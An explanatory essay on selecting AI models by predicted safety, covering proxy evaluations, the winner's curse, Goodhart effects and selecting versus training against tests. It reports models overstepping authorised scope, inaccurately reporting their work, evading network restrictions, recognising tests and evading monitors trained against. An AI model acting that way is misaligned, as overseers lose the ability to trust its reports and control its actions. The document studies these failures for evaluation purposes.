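# Choosing AI systems by predicted rather than observed safety

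## What does it mean to choose an AI system by its predicted safety?

Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually have more than one model they could release. Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and engineers can train each one further to make several variants. Choosing among them by predicted safety means estimating, before release, how often each would misbehave with real users, and using those estimates to decide. Developers face the same problem earlier, when they decide which of several planned training runs to pay for. A *candidate* is any model, checkpoint or planned training run among which a developer chooses.

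A developer choosing which of three candidate models to release would like to know each one's *deployment rate*, which is how often a given misbehaviour occurs in real use, say per 10,000 conversations. Each rate covers one *failure mode*, a defined kind of misbehaviour such as deceiving the user about tool use. A candidate can deceive less often than its rivals but do worse on another failure mode, so calling one "the safest model" is a simplification. Instead of deployment rates, the developer has *proxy evaluations*, tests whose results stand in for behaviour in deployment. Both the rates and the test results also depend on a *grader*, a person or another model that follows fixed instructions to label each response as misbehaviour or not. If the developer rewrites those instructions, the measured rate changes even though the candidate hasn't.

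### Why the developer can't just watch

A developer can observe a deployment rate, such as how often a model deceives users, only after deploying the model, when the deception has already happened. A staged release reduces this problem a little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, describes a rollout that began with a limited set of organisations. But early customers are not a random sample of later ones, and the developer had already chosen the model before they used it.

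Comparing twenty checkpoints by observed safety would also require twenty separate slices of real traffic. Each slice would have to be large because serious failures are rare. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million conversations will contain 0.1 failures on average, and the developer has about a 90% chance of seeing none. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses the same figures to explain why its forecasting method misses such events.

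Some candidate systems don't exist yet. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, separates existing models from future ones because people can interact with an existing model but can only infer what a future one will do from the models they already have.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan thinks a developer probably can't test every situation in the laboratory, because real conditions vary too much. He gives the example of GPT-4, which was tested extensively before release. Users still found jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) shortly afterwards.

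### What a prediction can rest on

Test scores are the most familiar basis for choosing between AI systems. The developer gives each candidate the same prompts and counts the bad responses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 published safety tests and found that 79% used a simple pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only measure.

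A developer with existing users can also use *deployment simulation*, which means replaying past conversations with users and having the candidate write the next response. The part of the conversation before that response is the *prefix*. Replays are much closer to real use than most written tests are, but the developer needs a working candidate and access to private conversations to run them.

A planned training run has not yet produced a model to query, so the developer examines the examples it intends to train on and tries to predict what behaviour they will produce. Of these methods, only this one can save the cost of a bad run, but it also relies on the least direct evidence of the model's behaviour.

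### From a test result to a deployment rate

A little notation makes it easier to see where predictions go wrong. Suppose conversations fall into kinds of situation, *s*. Write p(s) for the share of real conversations that are of kind *s*, and m(c, s) for how often candidate *c* misbehaves in that situation. The deployment rate is then

D(c) = Σ p(s) × m(c, s),

summed over all situations. A test has its own mix of situations, q(s), which its designers have usually picked for difficulty, so the test result is

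T(c) = Σ q(s) × m(c, s).

Even with unlimited test prompts and a perfect grader, T and D will generally differ, because q is not p. This is the simplest case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which people make or check a prediction and those in which they use it. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), test results support statistical predictions about further tasks drawn from the same set. It is much less clear how far they carry over to another context.

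Chan points out that predicting a model's safety requires knowing both which conditions the model will meet and how its behaviour in them will differ from its behaviour under test. In the notation above, m can change as well as q. A model may act differently in a test because a simulated tool returns odd results, or because of *evaluation awareness*, its ability to tell that somebody is testing it.

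The shift between testing and real use can be large, and a test can understate how well a model behaves. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, so no single fixed correction would have repaired all six scores. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

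A *base rate* is how common something is in a whole population. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that contain such a request. In their test, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times as common in the real conversations they used. The product is therefore about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, a roughly eight hundredfold difference. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) These figures don't measure severity, and a developer may reasonably worry more about the rarer failure.

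A grader's false positives also matter more when misbehaviour is rare, so a grader that is adequate for a stress test can badly distort a forecast of a rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 real responses, and the grader catches all ten but wrongly flags one clean response in a thousand. It will flag about 100 clean responses, so the developer will record about 110 cases instead of 10. On a stress test of the same size where the model misbehaves a tenth of the time, the same grader would wrongly flag about 90 responses and correctly flag 10,000, so its errors would barely change the measured rate.

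### Ranking, accepting and forecasting

Developers use predictions to rank candidates, to accept or reject a candidate against a threshold, and to forecast a rate of misbehaviour. These uses require different things from a test, so a test can be good for one and useless for another. The figures below are invented and give cases of misbehaviour per 10,000 conversations or test prompts.

| Candidate | True deployment rate | Stress test | Everyday test |
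|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 900 | 13 |
| B | 12 | 1,500 | 11 |
| C | 14 | 2,400 | 12 |

The stress test ranks the three candidates correctly, so a developer that only wants the safest one can use it and will release A. The developer may also want to know how many incidents to expect over ten million conversations. Taken at face value, the stress test predicts 900,000 for A, but the true number is 10,000.

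The everyday test would have given an estimate of 13,000 incidents, which is close enough for planning. Every rate it produces is within a factor of 1.3 of the true rate, but it ranks the candidates in the wrong order and puts the safest last. A developer who relied on that ranking would release B and accept two extra incidents per 10,000 conversations. Ranking errors are most likely when the candidates' rates are close, which is also when choosing the wrong candidate adds the fewest incidents per conversation. Over ten million conversations, this error would still add 2,000 incidents.

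Whether a test passes the right candidates depends on where the developer sets the threshold. With a limit of 20 per 10,000, the everyday test correctly passes all three candidates, while the stress test, read literally, fails them all. With a limit of 11 per 10,000, the everyday test wrongly rejects A and wrongly passes B.

Ranking systems requires only that those with higher deployment rates get higher test scores. The test can exaggerate the rates by any amount as long as it keeps the systems in the right order. To apply a threshold, the developer must also know which score corresponds to its limit. To forecast deployment rates, it must know how every score converts to a rate.

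OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The test drew on an incident that summer in which models under test broke into another company, Hugging Face. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. This is strong evidence that Astra is safer than Sol on that one failure mode. It does not mean that Sol overstepped in half of its ordinary work or that Astra never will, because ordinary work contains far fewer impossible tasks and is far more varied.

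To convert scores into rates, a developer needs a *reference set*: earlier models or training runs whose proxy results and later outcomes are both known. Suppose, in the invented table, that the developer has already released A and B, and C is new. The stress-test figure was 90 times the deployment rate for A and 125 times for B. Dividing C's 2,400 by the average of those two ratios gives a forecast of about 22 per 10,000. That is more than 50% above the actual rate of 14, but much closer than 2,400. Two models make a very small reference set, and the method assumes that C's ratio is roughly similar to theirs, which a new training method might change.

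Whether to trust such forecasts depends on their *calibration*, which is how closely predicted rates or probabilities match observed frequencies. If a developer is 90% sure of each of many forecasts, about nine in ten should come true. OpenAI registered predictions in advance for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking. It judged its forecasting method separately on direction (whether the rate rose or fell with the new model) and on closeness to the observed rate, which it treats as the harder standard. Predicting direction amounts to ranking the old and new models.

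That check has to wait for a release. Chan proposes a check that could be done earlier, in which the developer sees the results of a first batch of tests, predicts the results of a second batch that it cannot run, and is scored on its predictions. A developer that does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions probably doesn't understand how its model's behaviour carries over to new situations, and a regulator could respond by demanding more testing. Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth doing, because one could simply run the wider tests instead. It also shows only that the developer can predict the results of one batch of tests from another, and deployment may differ from the first batch more than the second batch does.

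The threshold for releasing a model should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chan notes that overestimating a model's safety may do more damage than underestimating it, since the public bears the harm. Let H be the harm from releasing an unsafe model, B the harm from withholding a safe one, and p the probability that the candidate is unsafe. Releasing has the lower expected harm when p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, or when p is below B / (B + H). If a wrong release does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the developer should release only when it puts the probability that the model is unsafe under 10%. This calculation needs a calibrated probability, so a test score alone isn't enough.

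In practice, developers set thresholds on scores anyway. *Declare and Justify* describes the standard procedure for dangerous capabilities: design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and take some action, such as withholding release, if it can. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra lists an evaluation of alignment (the degree to which a model does what people intend) that a model has to pass before the company's own staff may use it. A model that crosses a threshold isn't always rejected. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk rulebook, and it prepared stronger safeguards and went ahead.

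### A candidate rejected before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, probably in ChatGPT and Codex, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reports its work to the user.

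OpenAI's decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a threshold decision made on proxy evidence. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model carried on without asking permission in tests, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to describe accurately what it had done. Eight days earlier, an OpenAI model had slipped past internet restrictions during training, but OpenAI says that model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

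Jain told CBS News that the candidate still did better than earlier models on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets difficult, and described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. The trade-off makes sense because a model that tries harder to get past obstacles will also try to get past some that people put there on purpose. A developer ranking its candidates on persistence would have preferred this one.

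OpenAI has published much less about its evidence than about its conclusion. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them. Jain's statement gives no scores, pass mark or number of test cases. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI forecast how often either problem would occur in deployment or simply compared test results with the previous model's. Outsiders therefore can't tell by how much the model fell short, or how much of the gap might be due to chance.

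OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra hints at where the bar lies. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, according to which the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Apparently OpenAI does not require a new model to match the old one on every measure and will accept some loss of candour if the other results hold up, though it hasn't said how much.

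Nobody will find out whether rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra was correct, because it was never released and so has no deployment rate with the public. Any developer that screens this way has the same difficulty, since only the models it releases produce outcomes. Its reference set fills up with candidates that passed. The developer can learn from experience that a bad model passed a test, but it has no comparable way of learning that a good model failed one.

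## How much safer is the candidate that a test score picks?

OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because it did not meet a set standard. A developer with several candidates can also compare them and choose the one with the best score. If the scores track safety at all, this is better than picking at random, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. A short calculation gives its expected size.

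### The expected gain from taking the best of *n*

Suppose a developer scores *n* candidates on a test where a higher score means safer behaviour. Each candidate has a score X and a true safety V. Across the candidates, X and V have standard deviations σ_X and σ_V and correlation ρ.

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of *n* candidates scores on average κ × σ_X above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

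Only part of that lead is real. The best straight-line prediction of V from X has a slope of ρ × σ_V / σ_X, so a candidate one point ahead on the test is on average that many points ahead in true safety. Multiplying the winner's lead by this slope gives

expected gain = ρ × σ_V × κ.

With a perfect test the gain would be σ_V × κ, so ρ is the share of that gain that the actual test achieves. The gain is small when σ_V is small, as it probably is for checkpoints saved a few hours apart in the same training run.

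Animal breeders use the same calculation in the *breeder's equation*, R = h²S. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the trait's heritability. For a safety test, S is the winner's measured lead, R is its expected true lead, and h² becomes the test's *reliability*, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between candidates. If each score is the true value plus an independent error, ρ is the square root of the reliability and the two formulas agree.

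If ten candidates' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on a test with a reliability of 0.5, the winner's expected lead over the average is 1.54 × 10, or about 15.4 points. Its expected true lead is half that, 7.7 points. Given a measured lead of 15.4 points, the true lead has a standard deviation of 5 points, so there is about a 6% chance that the chosen candidate is worse than average.

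The developer could improve on this by training more candidates or by testing the same ones for longer.

| | Measured lead | Expected true lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates | 15.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Twenty candidates, same test | 18.7 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Ten candidates, test twice as long | 13.3 | 8.9 | 4.4 |

Both changes need the same number of test responses. Testing twenty candidates gives a slightly safer winner, but it requires ten more training runs and leaves the developer with a much more misleading score.

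A reliability of 0.5 may sound low, but safety tests can easily do worse. Suppose the candidates misbehave on about 10% of prompts and their true rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 500 prompts each, chance alone adds a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the reliability is only about 0.36. Raising it to 0.8 would take 3,600 prompts per candidate. (If every candidate answers the same prompts, some of the luck is common to all of them and doesn't affect their order, so the ranking is somewhat more reliable than this.)

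More prompts reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. If even an endlessly long version of the test would correlate only 0.6 with safety in deployment, ρ in the example falls from 0.71 to 0.42, and picking the highest scorer of ten gains 0.65 standard deviations of true safety instead of 1.09. Two safety tests can disagree about which model is safer, which couldn't happen if both tracked safety in deployment perfectly.

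### The winner's curse

The winner's score in the example overstates its lead by 7.7 points. This is the *winner's curse*, the tendency of the top score to exceed that candidate's true quality, even when each candidate's score is correct on average. A candidate is more likely to come top when the error in its score is positive, so the winner's error is positive on average. In the notation above, the expected overstatement is (1 − h²) × σ_X × κ.

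Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model from the Qwen family wrote four new versions of its own instructions, a small test scored them, and the loop kept the best version if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang also scored the versions on 600 questions that the loop never used, to compare each measured gain with the real one. When the test had 16 questions, the real lead of a round's best version over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

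Their model splits the error in a measured gain into two parts. One part is shared by all versions in a round, because they are tested on the same questions and compared with the same incumbent. The other part is individual to each version, and only this part affects which version wins. The model's predictions of the ratio of real to measured lead were off by an average of 0.064 assuming normal distributions, and 0.034 using the actual distribution of effects. So the breeder's equation seems to work for language models, at least for a single round.

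In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang let the loops run for many rounds on the same questions. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They found similar errors in GEPA, a program that searches for better instructions. With 16 test questions, its measured improvement on sorting bank customers' queries was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was about 1.2. The other tasks were classifying questions and school mathematics. None of the tasks measured safety, so the errors may be larger or smaller on a test of deception, although the statistics are the same.

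The problem is smaller on public leaderboards, which have far more test items. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 14 of them. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of a leaderboard's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and measured how much higher each sample's winner scored on that sample than on the full set. They then rescaled this difference for the number of tasks to estimate how inflated the leaderboard's top score is.

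On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, the top score was overstated by an estimated 0.9 points. Correcting for this lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. If all the entries had been equally good, with independent errors, the overstatement would have been about 5 points. It is smaller because most entries are too far behind to win by luck, and because different entries tend to fail the same tasks. But 0.9 points still matters when leads are small. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across the 14 leaderboards, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a set of only 50 tasks.

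The winner's curse can also change a decision. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned the prompts of eleven models on mathematics and law questions and tested whether the tuned version beat the default. Reporting the winner's own score gave the right answer in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for their correction, and overstated accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. These figures probably exaggerate the curse, because the "right answer" is based on a rule that weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally, giving a prompt that is 5 points more accurate only about 5% more weight. Part of the gap is therefore the winner's real advantage over the rest of the shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can include differences between reporting rules.

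### Shrinkage and fresh tests

The cheapest correction is *shrinkage*, which means pulling each score towards the average in proportion to the test's unreliability:

corrected score = mean + h² × (score − mean).

If the ten candidates average 70 and the winner scores 85.4, the winner's corrected score is 77.7. A developer who requires 80 would accept this candidate on its raw score and reject it after the correction. Shrinkage doesn't change the order of candidates when the test is equally reliable for all of them, so it is mainly useful for forecasts and threshold decisions.

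A developer can estimate the reliability by taking the variance of the measured scores and subtracting the variance that sampling alone would produce. When Hu and Tang used this estimate to shrink the winners' leads, the average lead came within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points before. However, the reliability estimate from any single run was imprecise. With 16 questions, its standard deviation was between 0.12 and 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1.

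A developer can also retest the winner on prompts that played no part in choosing it. Luck on those prompts didn't help it win, so its new score is right on average for that kind of test. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is sampling noise, and it was still as large as a typical gain. If the developer retests five finalists and takes the best new score, that score will again be too high on average, though by less.

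Xu and colleagues used the same idea to check their correction. They chose winners on half of each leaderboard's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The uncorrected top scores were off by 2.38 points on average and the corrected ones by 0.73. A larger test would also have helped, but halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't help if the same biased instrument scores them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. The true benefit of a treatment rises steadily to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. The fitted line is accurate almost everywhere, with a typical error below 6. But it keeps rising after 0.99, so anyone who trusts it picks a dose of 1, expects a benefit of 99.5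 and gets none. Fitting a line to new data produces the same line, and so the same wrong prediction.

A more realistic simulation assigned refugees to cities when no assignment could raise employment above the level from random placement. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Of 55 management-science papers that chose a policy with a fitted model, 53 were exposed to this error.

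An automated grader could cause the same problem in a safety test. If it overlooks one style of deception, a candidate that deceives in that style will win, even when retested on fresh prompts. To catch the error, the developer needs a different grader, such as trained people reading a sample of the responses. Bastani and colleagues accept fresh data as a remedy when there are a few fixed options and someone measures each one directly and without bias. Choosing among ten candidates with careful human grading comes close to that case.

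### Replacing a model that already works

The choice is often between a new candidate and the model already in service. If the candidate is 3 points worse and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3 points, the candidate will still score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases, the test overstates the change by about 4.6 points on average, so a 3-point loss looks like a gain of about 1.6 points.

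A developer who accepts every apparent improvement may therefore gradually make the system worse. Hu and Tang describe the extreme case, in which every proposed change does the same small amount of harm. Each accepted change then looks like an improvement while true performance falls. In their experiments, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of new versions were better than the version they would have replaced.

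The textbook remedy is to require a minimum measured gain. Let μ be the average true effect of a change, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard deviation of the test's error. If the errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to accept a change only if its measured gain exceeds −μ × e² / s². For example, if the average change reduces safety by 2 points, the effects have a standard deviation of 2, and the test error has a standard deviation of 4, the minimum gain is 8 points.

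In Hu and Tang's full runs, however, this kind of rule did no better than accepting every apparent gain. A version they calibrated on pilot runs finished 2.1 points lower on average, with a standard error of 1.1. They suggest this may be because part of the incumbent's score came from luck on the same questions, which already raises the bar for later candidates. The stricter rule may still be worth having for a safety decision, where accepting a worse model does more harm than missing a better one, but these experiments give no evidence that it would find safer models.

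### Goodhart's law and extreme scores

The formula for the expected gain doesn't hold for every kind of error. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is often worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more specific version for training, in which optimising a proxy improves the true objective at first but makes it worse once the correlation between them breaks down.

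When errors are independent and normally distributed, picking the best of *n* candidates causes only a mild form of this. As *n* grows, the winner's score overstates its true safety by more, but its expected true safety keeps rising. In the example, each extra point of measured lead corresponds to an average of half a point of true safety, whether there are ten candidates or a thousand.

Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, are far more damaging. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has light tails and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the required score rises. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, the expected true value instead falls back to the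 overall average, which is no better than choosing at random.

Suppose that one candidate in a hundred triggers a fault that adds 50 to 500 points to its score. The fault has a 10% chance of occurring among ten candidates, but is almost certain to occur several times among a thousand, and the winner will then be the candidate whose score it raised the most. If true safety has a standard deviation of 7 points, as in the ten-candidate example, the winner's expected true lead is under a point, so training more candidates has made the choice worse.

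A test scored from 0 to 100% can't have errors of that size, though a grader that sometimes crashes and marks every response as safe would do similar damage. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which score responses roughly as people would. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they measured the scores of individual responses, not how errors vary across whole candidate models.

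The assumption that true safety and error are independent may be the weaker one, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice. The slope that converts a measured lead into a true one depends on σ_V² plus the covariance between true safety and error. If less safe candidates recognise tests and behave well in them, they have large positive errors, which makes the covariance negative. If the covariance equals −σ_V², the top scorer is on average no safer than a random pick, and if it is more negative than that, the top scorer is on average less safe.

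### Why the best of ten may still be unacceptable

The formula gives how much safer the chosen candidate is than the average candidate, which may itself be very unsafe. Suppose ten candidates deceive users in an average of 200 of 10,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of 30, and the developer's limit is 20 per 10,000. With a perfect test, the developer would pick a candidate with a rate of about 154. With a test that has a reliability of 0.5, the rate would be about 167. Even with a hundred candidates and a perfect test, the developer would only reach about 125.

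To get below the limit, the developer has to train the candidates differently, so that the average falls or the spread widens. Selection is most useful when some candidates are already acceptable and the developer needs to find them.

### When candidates simply pass or fail

A test used as a gate either passes or fails a candidate, and the useful quantity is the chance that a candidate that passes is safe. Matt MacDermott gives a simple example in an essay listed in the related work of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) Suppose a developer's ideas for training an aligned model work 10% of the time, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

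If 100 of 1,000 candidates are aligned, and a test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned candidates, then 90 aligned and 90 misaligned candidates pass. Half of the candidates that pass are therefore aligned. That is five times the share without a test, but far below the 90% that most people would expect from a test with this accuracy.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that a candidate is aligned start at 1 to 9. Aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. That multiplier is called the *likelihood ratio*. MacDermott accepts that real conditions could be much worse. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and the likelihood ratio is 2, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

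Even odds wouldn't satisfy the cautious developer from the earlier example, whose limit for the chance of misalignment was 10%. Meeting that limit from a 10% base rate of alignment takes a likelihood ratio of 81, and reducing the chance to 1% takes 891.

A second test with the same error rates could supply the missing evidence, depending on whether the two tests make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 81 and the chance of alignment after two passes is exactly 90%. If their errors are fully shared, the second test always gives the same result as the first and the chance stays at 50%. For partly shared errors, we can assume that the second test copies the first test's result in some share of cases and is independent in the rest.

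| Share of copied verdicts | Chance that a candidate passing both tests is aligned | Training runs needed per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 11 |
| 20% | 77% | 9 |
| 50% | 63% | 7 |
| 100% | 50% | 6 |

Even 20% copying removes a third of what the new test could have added. Two tests that use the same grader or similar prompts may well share more than that. A developer adding a test would therefore do better to choose one that works differently, even if it is somewhat less accurate on its own.

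### Selecting with a test and training against it

The developer could penalise failure on the test during training instead of discarding candidates that fail. MacDermott argues that this is much worse. In his example, the test is easy to get round because for every misaligned model that fails, there is a very similar misaligned model that passes.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps that reduce the penalty. For a misaligned model that fails, the smallest change that reduces the penalty is probably to become the similar model that passes and is still misaligned. All 1,000 candidates might then pass, of which 100 would be aligned, the same 10% as with no test. Rejecting failures and starting again draws new models from the same source until one passes, without pushing any model towards passing, so the 50% figure follows directly from the assumptions. MacDermott is less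 certain about the training case, because the effect of training also depends on the rest of the objective.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a common procedure that combines selection and training. A model writes several responses, a separate reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the model on the pick. The effect on misalignment depended on the starting model. For one with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrowly flawed data, misalignment fell in 15 of 20 runs, but only by half a percentage point. The paper concludes that developers should audit the procedure for its effects on alignment. It doesn't test MacDermott's claim directly, since the reward model wasn't a misalignment test, but it does show that selection stops being neutral once the developer trains on the results.

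### How well the distinction holds up

MacDermott's calculation for rejecting failures assumes that each new candidate has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. But candidates from one developer share data, methods and people, so they are likely to fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that the developer's whole approach works and every candidate is aligned, and a 90% chance that none is. If the first candidate passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But each failure is evidence that the whole approach doesn't work, so the chance is only 10% if one candidate fails and the next passes, and about 1% after two failures and a pass.

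A developer who keeps training until a model passes will always get a pass eventually, and across all such searches only 10% of the accepted models will be aligned. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Either way, the number of failed candidates is important evidence, and a developer who reports only the model that passed omits that evidence.

Developers also study why one candidate failed and change the next accordingly, so the candidates aren't random draws. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes this as a benefit of detecting misalignment, because developers can look for ways to remove it by iterating, or even training, against their detectors. It adds that a more robust detector is more useful for this. But when a change turns a fail into a pass, the same test can't show whether the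 change removed the misbehaviour or only the sign of it that the test detects. With more rounds of adjustment, the process becomes more like slow training against the test.

MacDermott concedes that real developers search adaptively, but thinks that overfitting to a test used only for selection is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to a training objective. Hu and Tang's loops offer some evidence, because their search was adaptive and reused the same questions for up to 20 rounds. Late in the search, the score was inflated by 13.6 points relative to its starting error with 16 questions, and by 1.7 points with 256. This supports MacDermott if the test is large, but suggests that a small test quickly becomes unreliable when reused. The evidence is only indirect, because a larger test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't close a loophole that every question shares.

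It is also hard to find a test that is independent of training. Developers commonly train models on ratings of whether a response looks honest and harmless, and many safety tests measure something very similar. A misaligned model may have learned to pass such a test before anybody uses it for selection, in which case the test's likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than the developer thinks.

The same fact can support training on tests, since these ratings may be part of why current models behave as well as they do. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against proxies for desired behaviour can help produce it. The related work it lists includes a study by the research group FAR whose title states that lie detectors can induce either honesty or evasion.

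The final odds are the base odds times the likelihood ratio, and training on a test can raise the base rate while lowering the ratio. Suppose that training makes every model pass, so the test no longer separates aligned models from misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, the developer is then better off only if training also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%. At 40%, it would have done better to keep the test for selection, provided that it could afford the five or six training runs that selection needs on average. If it can afford only one run, selection has an 18% chance of producing a candidate that passes, and training on the test looks much more attractive.

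A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by training on some tests and keeping others out of training. The reserved tests need to differ from the training tests in prompts, grader and method. Otherwise, a model that has learned to satisfy the training tests will pass the reserved ones for the same reason.

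## Do safety tests agree on which model is safer?

A developer can't compare a test with a candidate's deployment rate until after release, but it can compare tests with one another at any time. If a score predicts safety in general, it should rank models in much the same order as other safety scores do. Social scientists check tests in this way for *convergent validity*, which is agreement with other tests of the same property, and *discriminant validity*, which is the absence of close agreement with tests of different properties. For safety tests, the main property to rule out is general capability, because a model that knows more and follows instructions better will score higher on many tests, whatever they are supposed to measure.

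### Measuring agreement between rankings

Published safety tests, or *benchmarks*, use different scales, so researchers usually compare the models' rankings on each test. In this invented example, a rank of 1 marks the safest model on each test.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |

*Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Tests 1 and 2 disagree only about the order of A and B, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tests 1 and 3 disagree only about where D belongs, but that reverses three of the six pairs, so tau is (3 − 3) / 6, or 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs on which two tests agree is (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0 therefore means they agree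 on half the pairs, as two random orders would on average.

The other common measure, *Spearman's rho*, depends on how far each model moves. If d is the change in a model's rank and n the number of models,

rho = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

In the table, rho is 0.8 between tests 1 and 2 and −0.2 between tests 1 and 3. Rho and tau both run from −1 to 1, but rho is usually further from zero on the same data, so a tau of 0.6 indicates stronger agreement than a rho of 0.6.

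Random error lowers the correlation between two tests' scores. If the tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and their errors are independent, that correlation is roughly the correlation between the properties they measure, multiplied by √(r₁ × r₂). Two tests of exactly the same property, each with a reliability of 0.5, would correlate at only about 0.5. A low correlation can therefore mean that two tests measure different things, or just that they are too short to be reliable.

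### Twelve models on four agent tests

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve recent models on four tests of *agents*, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model carries out. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. ODCV-Bench measures whether a model breaks rules when under pressure to hit a performance target.

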